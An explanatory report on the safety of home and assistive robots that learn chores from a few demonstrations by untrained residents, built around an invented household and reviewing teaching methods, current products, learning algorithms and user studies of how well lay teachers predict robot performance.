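# Safety of home and assistive robots that learn tasks from brief demonstrations by lay users

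## What does teaching a home robot involve?

In this report, a home robot is a machine that moves around a private home and handles the things in it, for example by picking up cups, opening doors or folding clothes. An assistive robot is one that aids or supports its user. Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, classify such robots by function rather than appearance, so the same model can be a household appliance in one home and an assistive robot in another. Assistive use may become common. The same paper cites estimates that more than 35% of Americans aged 65 and over live with a cognitive or physical impairment.

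Teaching a robot by demonstration means showing it a task instead of programming it. A person gives one or more examples, and software uses them to work out what the robot should do when it performs the task on its own. The method's appeal is that the person does not need to know how to program.

Manufacturers cannot install every task before sale because homes differ too much from one another and change from day to day. On a production line, the parts lie the same way each time and the light is steady. In a flat, a sock may have slid under the sofa, or someone may have moved the cups to another cupboard overnight (Компьютерра, 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, an article in the Russian technology press). Simulators reproduce this variety badly. In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), Zhu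 Zheng, a co-founder of the Chinese robot maker GigaAI, says that engineers can train a robot to dance or do flips largely in virtual environments, but that housework requires it to understand surroundings that keep changing.

A company can ship a robot with general abilities, such as walking, grasping or opening a door. Someone who knows or can see the household has to supply the particulars, such as which mug, which table and how close to a person's hand. This teacher may be a trained employee of the manufacturer or a resident with no training, and much of the safety problem depends on which of the two it is.

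### An invented household

The running example is an invented household. Ana is 79 and has a tremor in her hands. Her husband, Luis, has moderate dementia and spends most of the day in an armchair with a small table beside it. Mara, a paid carer, visits them. The couple's robot, which is not based on a particular product, has a wheeled base, a camera and one arm that ends in a gripper.

Ana wants the robot to take Luis his tea, so she shows it three times how to carry a mug from the kitchen counter to the table beside his chair. Ana is the *teacher*, the person who gives the demonstrations. Luis is the *care recipient*, the person the robot helps or touches, and he has not taught it anything. Mara is neither, and she may well walk into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a full mug across it, without having seen any of the demonstrations.

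### Demonstrations, policies and rollouts

A *demonstration* is one recorded example of a task. Several times a second the robot's computer stores what the sensors register (the camera picture, the position of each joint) together with the movement that follows. Written compactly, a demonstration is a list of pairs

(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T),

where o is an observation, a is the action at that moment and T is the number of moments recorded. Suppose the computer stores ten pairs a second and the trip from counter to table takes 40 seconds. Each of Ana's demonstrations then contains 400 pairs, and the three together contain 1,200. That sounds like a good deal of data, but it all comes from three trips across one room.

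The software uses these pairs to produce a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next, or a = π(o) in the same notation. It usually also relies on earlier training on many other tasks. The policy takes in the current camera picture, so the arm can follow a mug that Ana has put down ten centimetres further left. If the robot merely replayed Ana's first trip, the gripper would close where the mug stood then, even if no mug was there now. Learning is meant to provide this flexibility, but the rule is typically spread over millions of numbers, or far more, in a neural network, so Ana cannot read it to find out what the robot will do if Luis reaches out early.

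She can watch it, though. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the robot at a learned task, here one trip with one mug. The same policy can succeed in one rollout and fail in another because the mug, the light or Luis has moved.

### Three ways to show a task

In *kinesthetic teaching*, the teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand. The motors usually support the arm's weight so that it feels light, and sensors in the joints record the path. Human movements don't have to be converted into robot movements, because the recording is of the robot's own arm. But the teacher must stand or sit within reach of the arm, keep a grip on it, and guide several joints at once without twisting the gripper. To teach the tea task, Ana would also have to walk the robot across the room or move its base some other way. The recording would include her tremor, and she would be touching the robot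 throughout, close to whatever it is holding.

*Teleoperation* means steering the robot from a distance with a controller, headset or screen. The operator may be two metres away or on another continent. In *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University built a steering device called JoyLo. The operator moves a pair of small arms that mirror the robot's and have game controllers at their ends. The team used recordings of these sessions to train policies for everyday household activities. These activities required two-handed coordination, steady and accurate driving, and a long reach, often in the same task, and the operator has to manage all three at once.

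A teleoperator can sit down and needs little strength, but must have fine finger control, decent eyesight, and the ability to judge depth and contact through a camera. Some people feel sick in a headset. A tremor also makes teleoperation harder, though software can reduce it before it reaches the robot. If the system scales movements down to a fifth, a 10-millimetre shake in Ana's hand becomes 2 millimetres at the gripper. However, she must then move her hand five times as far to move the gripper the same distance.

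The remaining method is *performing the task on camera*. The teacher does the chore by hand while a camera, sometimes with a sensor glove, records it. For most people this is the least strange of the three methods, and it doesn't require a robot in the room. The difficulty lies in the software, which must convert the motion of a human hand into motion of a gripper with a different shape, and ordinary video doesn't directly measure how hard the hand squeezed. Sunday, a company developing a home robot named Memo, addresses part of this by sending people a $400 kit of glove and cameras. The glove matches Memo's three-fingered gripper, and the company puts the fidelity of the conversion at about 90%, according to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*, an investor research page. The figure is the company's own, and by itself it is little evidence of whether Memo could carry a full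 mug without tipping it. Skild AI, which develops control software for robots, teaches them new tasks from a single video, according to its partner NVIDIA. The deployment NVIDIA describes is in a factory, where the robots assemble computer hardware.

Teaching by performing a task on camera is awkward for assistive use because the teacher must be able to do the task. Ana may want the robot because she no longer trusts herself with hot tea. She could show the trip with an empty mug, but then the robot would not have seen a full one. Teleoperation depends least on her being able to do the task herself, and someone else, perhaps a relative in another town, could do it for her.

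### What is in homes in late 2026

The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X that is about 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for later delivery, and promised early owners a robot that could open doors, fetch items and switch off lights from the first day (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). On 30 April 2026, 1X reported that buyers had reserved 10,000 of them in five days (1X, 2026, *NEO Factory*). It also said that new robots were going first to its own staff for testing at home, and that the first customer shipments were still due in 2026. On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and listed fetching drinks among the chores that are surprisingly hard for current robots.

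A 1X employee teaches NEO new chores. The company's product page, *NEO*, offers an "Expert Mode" in which the owner books a 1X Expert to guide the robot remotely through a chore it does not know, which helps it learn. According to Компьютерра, the owner picks a task and a time in the app, the operator connects with a virtual-reality headset and does the job with the robot's hands, and the session becomes a training example. The operator sees the home during the session, which raises questions of consent. Owners can steer NEO themselves through the phone app and a headset, but 1X lists that as remote control and links the learning of unknown chores to its Experts.

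Outsiders can't easily judge how much NEO can do without such help. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern spent a day with it around the launch, and it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and brought water from the fridge. According to Компьютерра, an operator in a headset controlled every one of those actions. That was a year ago, and the software may have improved since. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reported that 1X wants NEO to eventually help elderly and disabled people, and was still refining those uses.

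Cheaper machines are following. In July 2026, Weave Robotics launched Isaac 1, a $7,999 wheeled, fingerless robot that folds laundry and tidies up (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*).

GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a humanoid on wheels, in China on 20 May 2026. By 7 June the first batch of 100 had entered household testing, according to Shen and Du. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* said those 100 were going to employee housing attached to high-tech industrial zones, with free trials in Wuhan homes to follow in the first half of 2027. Zhu gave Shen and Du an earlier date, saying that trials would open to real households, including some with elderly residents, in the third quarter of 2026. Neither account describes a family buying one of the robots.

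At a model apartment in Wuhan, two S1 robots heated food, loaded a dishwasher and put away clothes after less than a month of on-site training. That is far more training than three demonstrations by a resident. Zhu added that the robot keeps learning through real-world use, but did not specify who supplies the examples. Robot housekeeping is still slow. Shen and Du also relay reports from people who tried it, in which tidying four books took more than five minutes and a robot sometimes spilled water when grasping a mug.

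Tau Robotics does serve ordinary customers, but it sells them cleaning visits rather than robots. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* report that its humanoids began cleaning homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, at $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. They vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI control each robot jointly. Tau uses operators, who work from a central location, because Koch believes current AI cannot fully control a humanoid alone, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. The company trains the robots itself. It requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit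 and excludes any task involving medication, as PYMNTS notes. Both rules would affect a household like Ana's, where the other adult has dementia.

Neither NEO, the SeeLight S1 nor Tau's cleaner has a documented feature that lets the robot learn a new policy from the resident's demonstrations. In late 2026, that is still confined to research laboratories. Hello Robot's Stretch, a light telescoping arm on a wheeled base, is a partial exception. Olatunji and colleagues explain that a user of the research edition can save a sequence of arm and base movements through a web page and call it up later as a function. This is closer to what Ana wants, but a saved sequence is a recording in the sense described above, and it will not adjust if the mug has moved.

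The older people in that study did no teaching either. Twelve participants aged 60 to 97, ten of them with a cognitive or mobility impairment, spent about two and a half hours with Stretch in a full-scale simulated home at the University of Illinois. The researchers drove the robot with a game controller to simulate a robot that obeys spoken commands, and it brought each participant a bottle of water. Eleven participants had never heard of, seen or used any of the types of robot on the researchers' questionnaire. Participants wanted Stretch to do routine jobs without being steered and to notice its own mistakes, but they also wanted to be able to overrule or stop it. One asked whether a robot that got a job wrong the first time could "learn and improve on that process" before the next time.

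## How does a robot learn from a few demonstrations?

Ana's three trips with the mug show the robot what to do in three arrangements of her home, but not what to do when the mug is somewhere else or someone has moved a chair. Every learning method fills that gap with something the teacher did not supply, and the methods differ mainly in what they add. Movement primitives add an equation for the shape of a movement. Retrieval methods add geometry, and pretrained models add what they learned from thousands of other recordings. Behaviour cloning adds very little, so it needs far more demonstrations.

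### Movement primitives

A movement primitive is a compact description of one movement that a computer can stretch to fit a new start and a new end. The best-known kind is the dynamic movement primitive. It treats the gripper as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the goal, and adds a learned push that bends the path into the demonstrated shape. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues, in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, describe such equations as attractor models, because the motion settles at the goal even if something disturbs it on the way. For one direction of movement, say height, a slightly simplified version of the equations in *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) is

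τ²ÿ = α(β(g − y) − τẏ) + (g − y₀) f(x)

τẋ = −γx

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the gripper's height at a given moment, ẏ its speed and ÿ its acceleration.
- y₀ is the height at the start, and g is the height at the goal.
- τ sets the duration. Doubling it makes the same movement take twice as long.
- α and β set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damping. Engineers usually choose β = α/4, at which the spring alone would bring the gripper to the goal quickly and without overshoot.
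- x is the phase, which stands in for the clock. It begins at 1 and falls towards 0, and the constant γ controls how fast it falls. ẋ is its rate of change.
- f(x) is the forcing term, which is the learned part. It is a weighted average of bell-shaped curves times x, so it fades out as the movement ends.

To learn from a demonstration, the computer works out the speed and acceleration along the recorded path, puts them into the equation and solves for f. It then adjusts the weights until the bell-shaped curves reproduce f. For a rollout, it keeps those weights, enters the current start and goal, and calculates the new path in small steps. Forward and sideways movement have their own equations but share the phase x, which keeps them synchronized. One demonstration is enough because the computer typically has to learn only a few dozen weights for each direction. Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues,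 in *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, built a library of such movements, labelled by task, and adapted each one by changing only its start and goal.

Someone still has to tell the robot what the goal is attached to. In *Teaching the Teacher* (2026), Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues let the teacher name a *reference object*, which carries a printed tag that the robot can track. If a teacher moves the arm to five inches above a bucket of sand and names the bucket, the system stores the goal as "five inches above the bucket". The goal then moves with the bucket, and the teacher can apply the same skill to a different bucket. If the teacher names nothing, the goal stays at the point in space where the demonstration ended. In Ana's home, a robot without a reference object would carry the mug to where the side table used to be and let go. A correct demonstration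 can also teach the wrong task, for example if the teacher names the wrong object.

The factor (g − y₀) in front of the forcing term causes a different problem. It scales the learned push with the distance between start and goal, which is sensible for a reach across a table but not for a lift. Suppose Ana moves a mug from the worktop onto a tray 2 cm higher, raising it 15 cm on the way to clear a sugar bowl. The lift is 7.5 times the height difference, and the original equation preserves that ratio. If the robot later has to put the mug on a shelf 20 cm above the worktop, the lift becomes 7.5 × 20 = 150 cm. The arm would hit a cupboard or reach the end of its travel before rising that far.

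Small changes can be just as bad. If the tray is 2 cm lower than the worktop instead of 2 cm higher, the equation inverts the lift and the robot moves the mug 15 cm downwards. *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2019) points out that the forcing term becomes zero if start and goal are at exactly the same height. The mug then slides straight into the sugar bowl. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021), a tutorial survey, lists this over-amplification among the "dangerous behaviors" of the classical form, together with high accelerations when the target changes during a movement.

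The correction dates from 2009. Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues, in *Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation*, published equations that reach new targets without these large accelerations. In this form the distance no longer multiplies the forcing term:

τ²ÿ = αβ[(g − y) − (g − y₀)x + f(x)] − ατẏ

The term (g − y₀)x cancels the spring's pull at the start, when x is 1, and then fades. The path to the shelf is now the demonstrated path plus an extra 18 cm that builds up smoothly, so the mug can't rise more than 33 cm. Ana couldn't tell which version her robot used until she asked it to reach a shelf.

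Probabilistic movement primitives store the average of several demonstrations and their spread around it. If Ana's paths differ in the middle of the room but meet at the table, the robot can treat the middle as flexible and the end as exact. Three paths give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a single path gives none.

A movement primitive takes a path, its timing and its end point from the demonstration. It assumes that the shape of the path is what matters and that another component can find the reference object. The basic equation has no term for Luis's hand. Engineers can add a term that steers the arm around obstacles, but the robot must detect the hand before the term can help.

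### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated action in each demonstrated situation. Nobody tells the computer which object matters or where the movement should end. The formula below uses θ for the weights, the numbers that make up the policy's neural network. Training looks for weights that make the *loss* small, where the loss measures how far the network's actions are from the teacher's:

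L(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ ‖π_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here oₜ and aₜ are a recorded observation-action pair, π_θ(oₜ) is the action the network outputs, and N is the number of pairs. The computer runs some of the observations through the network, compares the outputs with the recorded actions, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such change is called a *gradient step*, and training commonly takes many thousands.

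The squared distance has a known weakness. If Ana steers the robot to the left of a footstool on one trip and to the right on another, the average of the two gives the lowest loss, and the average runs through the footstool. Many systems instead have the network assign a probability to each possible action, and minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)

This loss is low when the network gives a high probability to what the teacher did. It lets the network keep both routes if the network can represent two separate options. Neither loss measures whether the tea arrives, so a one-centimetre error in mid-air counts the same as one at the edge of the table.

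Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy every recorded pair of observation and action from the demonstration. It assumes that later situations will resemble the recorded ones and that the camera can see whatever the teacher was reacting to. With little data the first assumption soon fails, because a small error gives the robot a view that Ana never recorded, and the network has no example to copy. The usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations, but no resident is going to give as many as this requires. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, note that one well-known system needed about 26,000 demonstrations for 100 tasks and another about 130,000 for 744, or roughly 175 to 260 per task. They put the figure for complex two-armed work at about 8,000 per task.

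### One demonstration for each of a thousand tasks

Dreczkowski and colleagues, at Imperial College London, avoided the need for most of this data by dividing each task into two phases. In the *alignment* phase, the gripper moves into position next to the object and can take almost any route. In the *interaction* phase, it manipulates the object, for example by pushing in a plug, and must move precisely.

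The demonstrator puts the gripper in position, starts the recording, performs only the interaction and attaches a short description. The computer keeps the recording as it is and does no further training. When someone requests a task, it looks for stored demonstrations with a matching description and picks the one whose object most resembles, in shape and position, what the camera sees now. This step is the *retrieval*. The computer then estimates how the object has moved and turned since the demonstration, and applies the same shift to the gripper:

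T_test = T_δ · T_demo

T_demo is the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the demonstration, T_δ is the object's displacement between the two scenes, and T_test is where the gripper should begin this time. The object in the description is therefore the reference object. The robot uses a motion planner to move its arm to T_test, then replays the recorded gripper velocities without using its camera.

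The team first compared this method with behaviour cloning, and with mixtures of the two, in 3,450 rollouts on a real robot arm. One experiment varied the number of demonstrations from one to 50 per task, and another spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. Full retrieval with three demonstrations per task beat every alternative, even when the alternatives had 50. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, dividing the task into phases made learning about ten times as data-efficient. Ordinary behaviour cloning was catching up as the number of demonstrations rose from ten to 50, and the team expects it to overtake retrieval eventually if the amount of data keeps growing. The low end of that range is the relevant one for a household.

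A separate test covered 1,000 tasks with 402 objects and a single demonstration per task. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, about a minute per task. The robot then tried each task twice, under varied lighting, with five to 20 other objects in view and the target object turned by up to 45 degrees. It succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 attempts. On another 100 tasks, with objects absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 68% of 200 attempts.

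Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping went well, with success above 80%, because they tolerate small errors. Plugs and small keys need millimetre accuracy and often failed. An evaluator traced the failures on the 1,000 demonstrated tasks to their causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example or typical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged position or orientation | 23.9% | The system overlooks a kettle's spout and approaches it back to front |
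| Wrong demonstration retrieved | 22.3% | Other things partly hide the object |
| Object not separated from its background | 19.5% | Transparent objects, cluttered scenes |
| Object held differently than in the demonstration | 20.2% | A tool sits at a new angle in the gripper |

Other errors in carrying out the movement make up most of the rest. The figures matter for Ana because the robot has to hold a mug of tea in its gripper. If it picks up the mug at a slightly different angle than in her demonstration, the difference remains until the end of the replay, and the robot has no chance to correct it.

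The method has a clear safety advantage because, as the team notes, a user can look at the estimated alignment before the arm moves and stop the robot if the alignment is wrong, and the interaction that follows is always one that somebody demonstrated. But the robot replays the movement without checking for obstacles. The tests included none in the path of the demonstrated movement, and the team expects that the robot would have ignored them and probably hit them. A wrist on the armrest would be such an obstacle.

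### Pretrained models that take a demonstration as a prompt

A vision-language-action model is a large network, pretrained on recordings of many tasks, that turns camera images and words into robot movements. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a review by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways of teaching such a model something new. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on the new demonstrations, which changes its weights. *In-context learning* leaves the weights unchanged and puts the demonstration into the model's input beside the current camera image, much as someone might paste a worked example into a chatbot's prompt. Researchers call either method one-shot learning when the model learns a task from a single demonstration.

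Several teams published results in 2026 on robots that learn a task from a single demonstration. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a video of a person doing the task. As the robot works, the model estimates how far through the task it is, predicts what the robot's cameras should show next, and calculates the movement that would produce those images. When the model received the whole video at once instead of tracking its progress, success fell from 62% to 21%.

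*One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CapPro, a system that gives an existing model, π0.5, a similar way to track the current stage. In the paper's simulations, feeding the demonstration video into the model without CapPro's processing lowered average success on new tasks from 10.5% to 6.9%.

*In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the ambiguity of video demonstrations. A video of Ana with a mug shows a path, an object, a grip, an order of steps and a result, but not which of these the robot should follow and which it should ignore. The paper's system, SimpleICL, learns this from training examples that vary one feature at a time.

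Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that accepts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot itself. The company did not train the model specifically for in-context learning.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Policy, a set-up that uses OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra instead of a dedicated robot model. GPT-6 Astra receives a demonstration, then chooses the arm's movements one request at a time. A separate controller checks and executes each request.

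| Study and system | Demonstration | Test | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HOST | One human video | 50 new tasks, 20 trials each | 62%, averaged over the subset used for comparison | About 17% for the best model with only a verbal instruction; 56% for the best model fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task |
| Chen and colleagues, CapPro, simulated | One human video | 26 new tasks, 200 trials each | 29.5% | 10.5% without the video |
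| Chen and colleagues, CapPro, real robot | One human video | 4 new tasks, 10 trials each | 72.5% | 45% without the video |
| Li and colleagues, SimpleICL | One human video | 8 new tasks at three levels of difficulty | 81%, 70% and 68% | 80%, 65% and 42% for the better of two models with only a verbal instruction |
| Generalist AI, GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 10 short tasks | 59% | 83% after 10 gradient steps on 5 minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations |
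| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-Policy | One human video | 2 tasks, 3 trials each | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 without the video |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because each team chose its own robot, tasks and test of success. They all show that a pretrained model can now learn from a single demonstration, often enough to succeed more than half the time at a task it couldn't do before. The model underlying CapPro failed all ten attempts at folding trousers without a demonstration video, but succeeded in seven of ten with one. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. CapPro's 72.5% includes perfect scores on two easy placing tasks and only two successes in ten attempts at sorting workpieces into containers.

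One of SimpleICL's eight tasks was serving tea. SimpleICL succeeded 73% of the time when the scene allowed only one task, and 57% when there was more than one way to carry out the task. At 57%, a robot that brought Luis four cups a day would fail with nearly two of them. The gripper might miss the cup or spill a hot drink in Luis's lap, and either failure would lower the success rate by the same amount.

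The HOST team tested what happened when a person moved an object while the robot was working. Success fell by a modest nine percentage points, a result that blind replay could not match. The team acknowledges that HOST still lacks information about contact forces, which video does not capture.

GPT-Policy's failures were more physical. Its two arms repeatedly collided with each other even though a controller checked each movement, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the existing safeguards are not enough for autonomous use. It was also slow. When given the video, it averaged 19 minutes per attempt to pick up a towel and 16 for a notebook. The model was better at interpreting the task than at controlling the arms, and a better demonstration might not fix that.

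Fine-tuning a robot on a new task can damage its old skills, because all the tasks share the same weights. In the HOST study, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models other than HOST on 50 demonstrations of a new task, then retested them on seven tasks they had already learned. The models kept between 20% and 43% of their earlier success. HOST kept its old skills because its weights never changed. If Ana's robot learned by fine-tuning, teaching it to fold towels could make it worse at the tea task, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

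### What earlier training adds to the demonstration

A pretrained model can learn from one example because it has already learned most of what it needs. HOST had trained on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks before it received any of the test videos. It performed poorly when the team trained it only on the smaller set that paired human videos with robot movements, and it improved steadily as they added the robot recordings back. Generalist AI found that the ten gradient steps behind its 83% result changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. The company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

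This earlier training settles questions that the teacher may not realise are open. In Moorman and colleagues' system, the teacher says which object the goal belongs to. With a video prompt, nobody specifies the object, and the robot's choice depends on its training data. When Li and colleagues moved the target object from its position in the video, SimpleICL still succeeded 79% of the time. A version whose training videos and robot recordings always had matching layouts succeeded 51% of the time and tended to reach for the object's old position, though Ana's video would be the same for both versions.

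Another such question is how to grip the object. Ana might hold the mug by its body so that Luis can take the handle. When SimpleICL's training included the same objects held in different ways, the robot used the demonstrated grip on a cup 87% of the time, compared with 60% without that variety.

Earlier training can also add whole actions that were not in the demonstrations. Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to put a block into a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed it, and sometimes put it back afterwards, although the demonstrations had not shown the paper being removed. After demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot swept with a banana when it had no brush. With a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Models that had learned only to place a single block sometimes began sorting blocks by colour.

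In a home, some of this improvisation would be welcome. A robot that lifts a newspaper off the side table before setting down the tea does what Ana would want. But it could also clear away Luis's glasses or his pill box, or push at his hand because it is where the mug should go. Generalist AI reports that improvisation becomes stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because a lightly adapted model stays closer to its earlier training. So the less a teacher has to show, the more of the robot's behaviour comes from recordings the teacher has never seen. A robot that only replays a movement does nothing Ana didn't demonstrate, so it runs into whatever is in the way. A robot with a pretrained model may stop, go round the object or move it, and Ana can't tell from her three demonstrations which it will do.

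## How well do lay users teach robots?

Ana's teaching can fail in two ways. The robot may not learn the tea task, or it may learn something other than what she thinks she taught it. The second failure is more dangerous because her mistaken belief might lead her to leave Luis alone with the robot. Researchers can measure both problems by asking teachers to predict how well the robot will do and then running the task.

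### One demonstration per skill

Moorman and colleagues asked 48 people, whose average age was 26, to each teach a robot arm two tasks by kinesthetic teaching: setting a table for two and mixing potting soil from sand, lime and manure. After a practice task, participants had up to 40 minutes for each of the two. They divided each task into skills, such as going to a bucket or scooping, demonstrated each skill once, and combined the skills in sequence into a "recipe". The robot learned each skill as a movement primitive.

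Every participant could replay a learned skill on the real arm, and one group of 12 had no other help. A second group of 12 could also use an augmented-reality headset to watch an animated robot perform the skill in the actual workspace before the real arm moved. The headset could show one skill applied to up to four objects at once, such as the same scooping movement at three buckets. A third group of 12 had advice from a language model, GPT-4o, instead of the headset, and a fourth group of 12 had both.

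The advice was mainly about how to divide the job into skills, which is hard for people who have never done it. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had described teaching robots long tasks in this way as an unsolved problem. GPT-4o listed the skills itself from a description of the scene, then compared the participant's list with its own. One participant proposed only "Scoop Material" and "Pour Material". GPT-4o recommended separating the movement to each bucket from the scooping or pouring, so that the robot could reuse each skill.

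GPT-4o also generated comments on individual demonstrations, but it sometimes misidentified objects, and participants who made more use of these comments did no better. The researchers left this function out of their final system. Much stronger models have appeared since and might give more useful comments.

After the teaching, the researchers ran the recipes on the arm and counted how many checkpoints it passed. Moving a fork had four checkpoints: bring the open gripper close to the fork, close the gripper on it, move over the right spot, and open the gripper there. Each job had six test tasks. Participants knew two of them while teaching. Two others needed new combinations of the same skills, such as adding a knife to a place setting. The last two repeated the known tasks after the researchers moved the objects. The table gives the average share of checkpoints passed.

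| Help beyond replay on the real arm | All tasks | Known tasks | New combinations | Known tasks, objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Augmented-reality preview | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Language-model advice | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| Both | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

With replay alone, the robot passed a third of the checkpoints on tasks that its teacher had prepared for, and about one in 16 after the objects moved. A movement primitive can follow a moved object if the teacher has named the right reference object and divided the task into suitable steps. Much of this drop therefore probably came from the teaching rather than the algorithm.

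The robot passed almost three times as many checkpoints overall when people had both a model's planning advice and a preview as when they had replay alone. Each aid by itself also gave a higher average than replay, but with 12 people in a group, those differences could be due to chance. The aids probably work better together because they address different mistakes. The advice helps a person decide which skills to teach, and the preview shows whether a skill still works at another bucket. One participant who had both didn't trust the model's advice to split up actions because it came without a reason, whereas the preview "would prove to me why".

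Participants with both aids spent longer teaching than those who had replay alone or replay plus the preview. The extra time may explain some of their advantage, although everyone had the same 40-minute limit.

Even 0.556 is a poor score for a robot that carries hot tea, and counting checkpoints overstates how well the robot performs. If the researchers had scored Ana's mug the way they scored a fork, a robot that gripped the mug and dropped it halfway across the room would have passed two of the four checkpoints. A robot that let go of the mug 30 centimetres above the table could have passed all four, because the last checkpoint depends on the gripper's horizontal position when it opens, not its height.

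The study did not measure injury, and the robot did not hand anything to a person in any of the tasks. According to the study's appendix, the researchers occasionally paused the clock for problems such as restarting the robot after an emergency stop, but emergency stops did not affect the score.

### Predicting what the robot will do

Participants also rated four statements about each task, for example that the robot would succeed and that it had understood what they wanted. Moorman and colleagues converted the ratings into a prediction p between 0 and 1 and compared it with c, the share of checkpoints the robot then passed:

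m = |p − c|

If a teacher's ratings come to 0.8 and the robot scores 0.2, the gap m is 0.6.

The gap was smaller for participants with both aids than for those with replay alone. The improvement appeared in the new combinations and the moved layouts. On the known tasks, the aids made no reliable difference to how well people predicted the result. This fits the fact that a replay shows only one rollout in one layout. If Ana watches the robot deliver one mug, she learns little about what it will do after Mara moves the side table.

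The formula ignores the direction of the error, so a teacher who expects 0.2 and gets 0.8 has the same gap as one who expects 0.8 and gets 0.2. Overestimating a robot is more dangerous, because people may leave it alone with someone it can hurt, whereas an underestimated robot only does less work than it could. A smaller average gap is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that fewer teachers were overconfident.

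Trust also varied with the kind of feedback people used. Participants who used the preview more often tended to trust the robot more (correlation 0.14), and those who replayed skills on the real arm more often tended to trust it less (−0.18). Both correlations are weak and pool several observations from each person. Cause and effect are also unclear, since people may have replayed skills more often because their robot kept failing.

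Higher trust after a preview is useful only if the preview is accurate. This one assumed that every grasp succeeds, so it would show the robot carrying Ana's mug to the table even if the real gripper was about to drop it. Participants who had less experience with robots or more negative attitudes towards them used the preview less. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, the people who most need the preview will use it less than others do.

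### Instruction and mistakes

Instruction before the first demonstration also helps. Cakmak and Takayama (2014), in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, left 30 people aged 19 to 70 alone with a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and asked them to program four skills, three that involved moving a pill bottle and one that involved folding a towel. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten people also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video, less than four minutes long, of someone working through the tutorial's steps.

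For each skill, more people succeeded in the video group than in either of the other groups. One person in the video group called for help, compared with four in the tutorial group and eight in the group with just the manual. All ten people in the video group watched the video to the end, but only two people finished the tutorial. Cakmak and Takayama caution that the effect of the video may be superficial, and that trial and error remained important. A failed trial is harmless with a pill bottle on a laboratory table, but could cause a spill with hot tea.

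A robot can also reduce teachers' mistakes by choosing what it asks them to show. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) compared a new way of making these requests with an older method called EARLY. The median participant still had 5 failed demonstration attempts with the new method, compared with 11 with EARLY. Participants found the two methods equally demanding.

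Begum (2025), who studies robot learning outside the laboratory, warns in a set of slides that policies learned from end-users' mistaken demonstrations may be unsafe. One remedy is to discard a bad demonstration, or the bad part of it, before training. But Begum also notes that even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for in the field, and that researchers do not yet have an automatic way to discard as little as possible. If Ana spills the tea on one of her three trips, discarding that trip removes a third of her data.

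### Which method suits which teacher?

Studies that compare ways of showing a task offer Ana little guidance, partly because their participants were unlike her. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people aged 22 to 28 made the same drawing both by hand with a tracked marker and by guiding a robot arm that held the marker. They found guiding the arm significantly more work. Someone with a weak grip would presumably notice the difference more.

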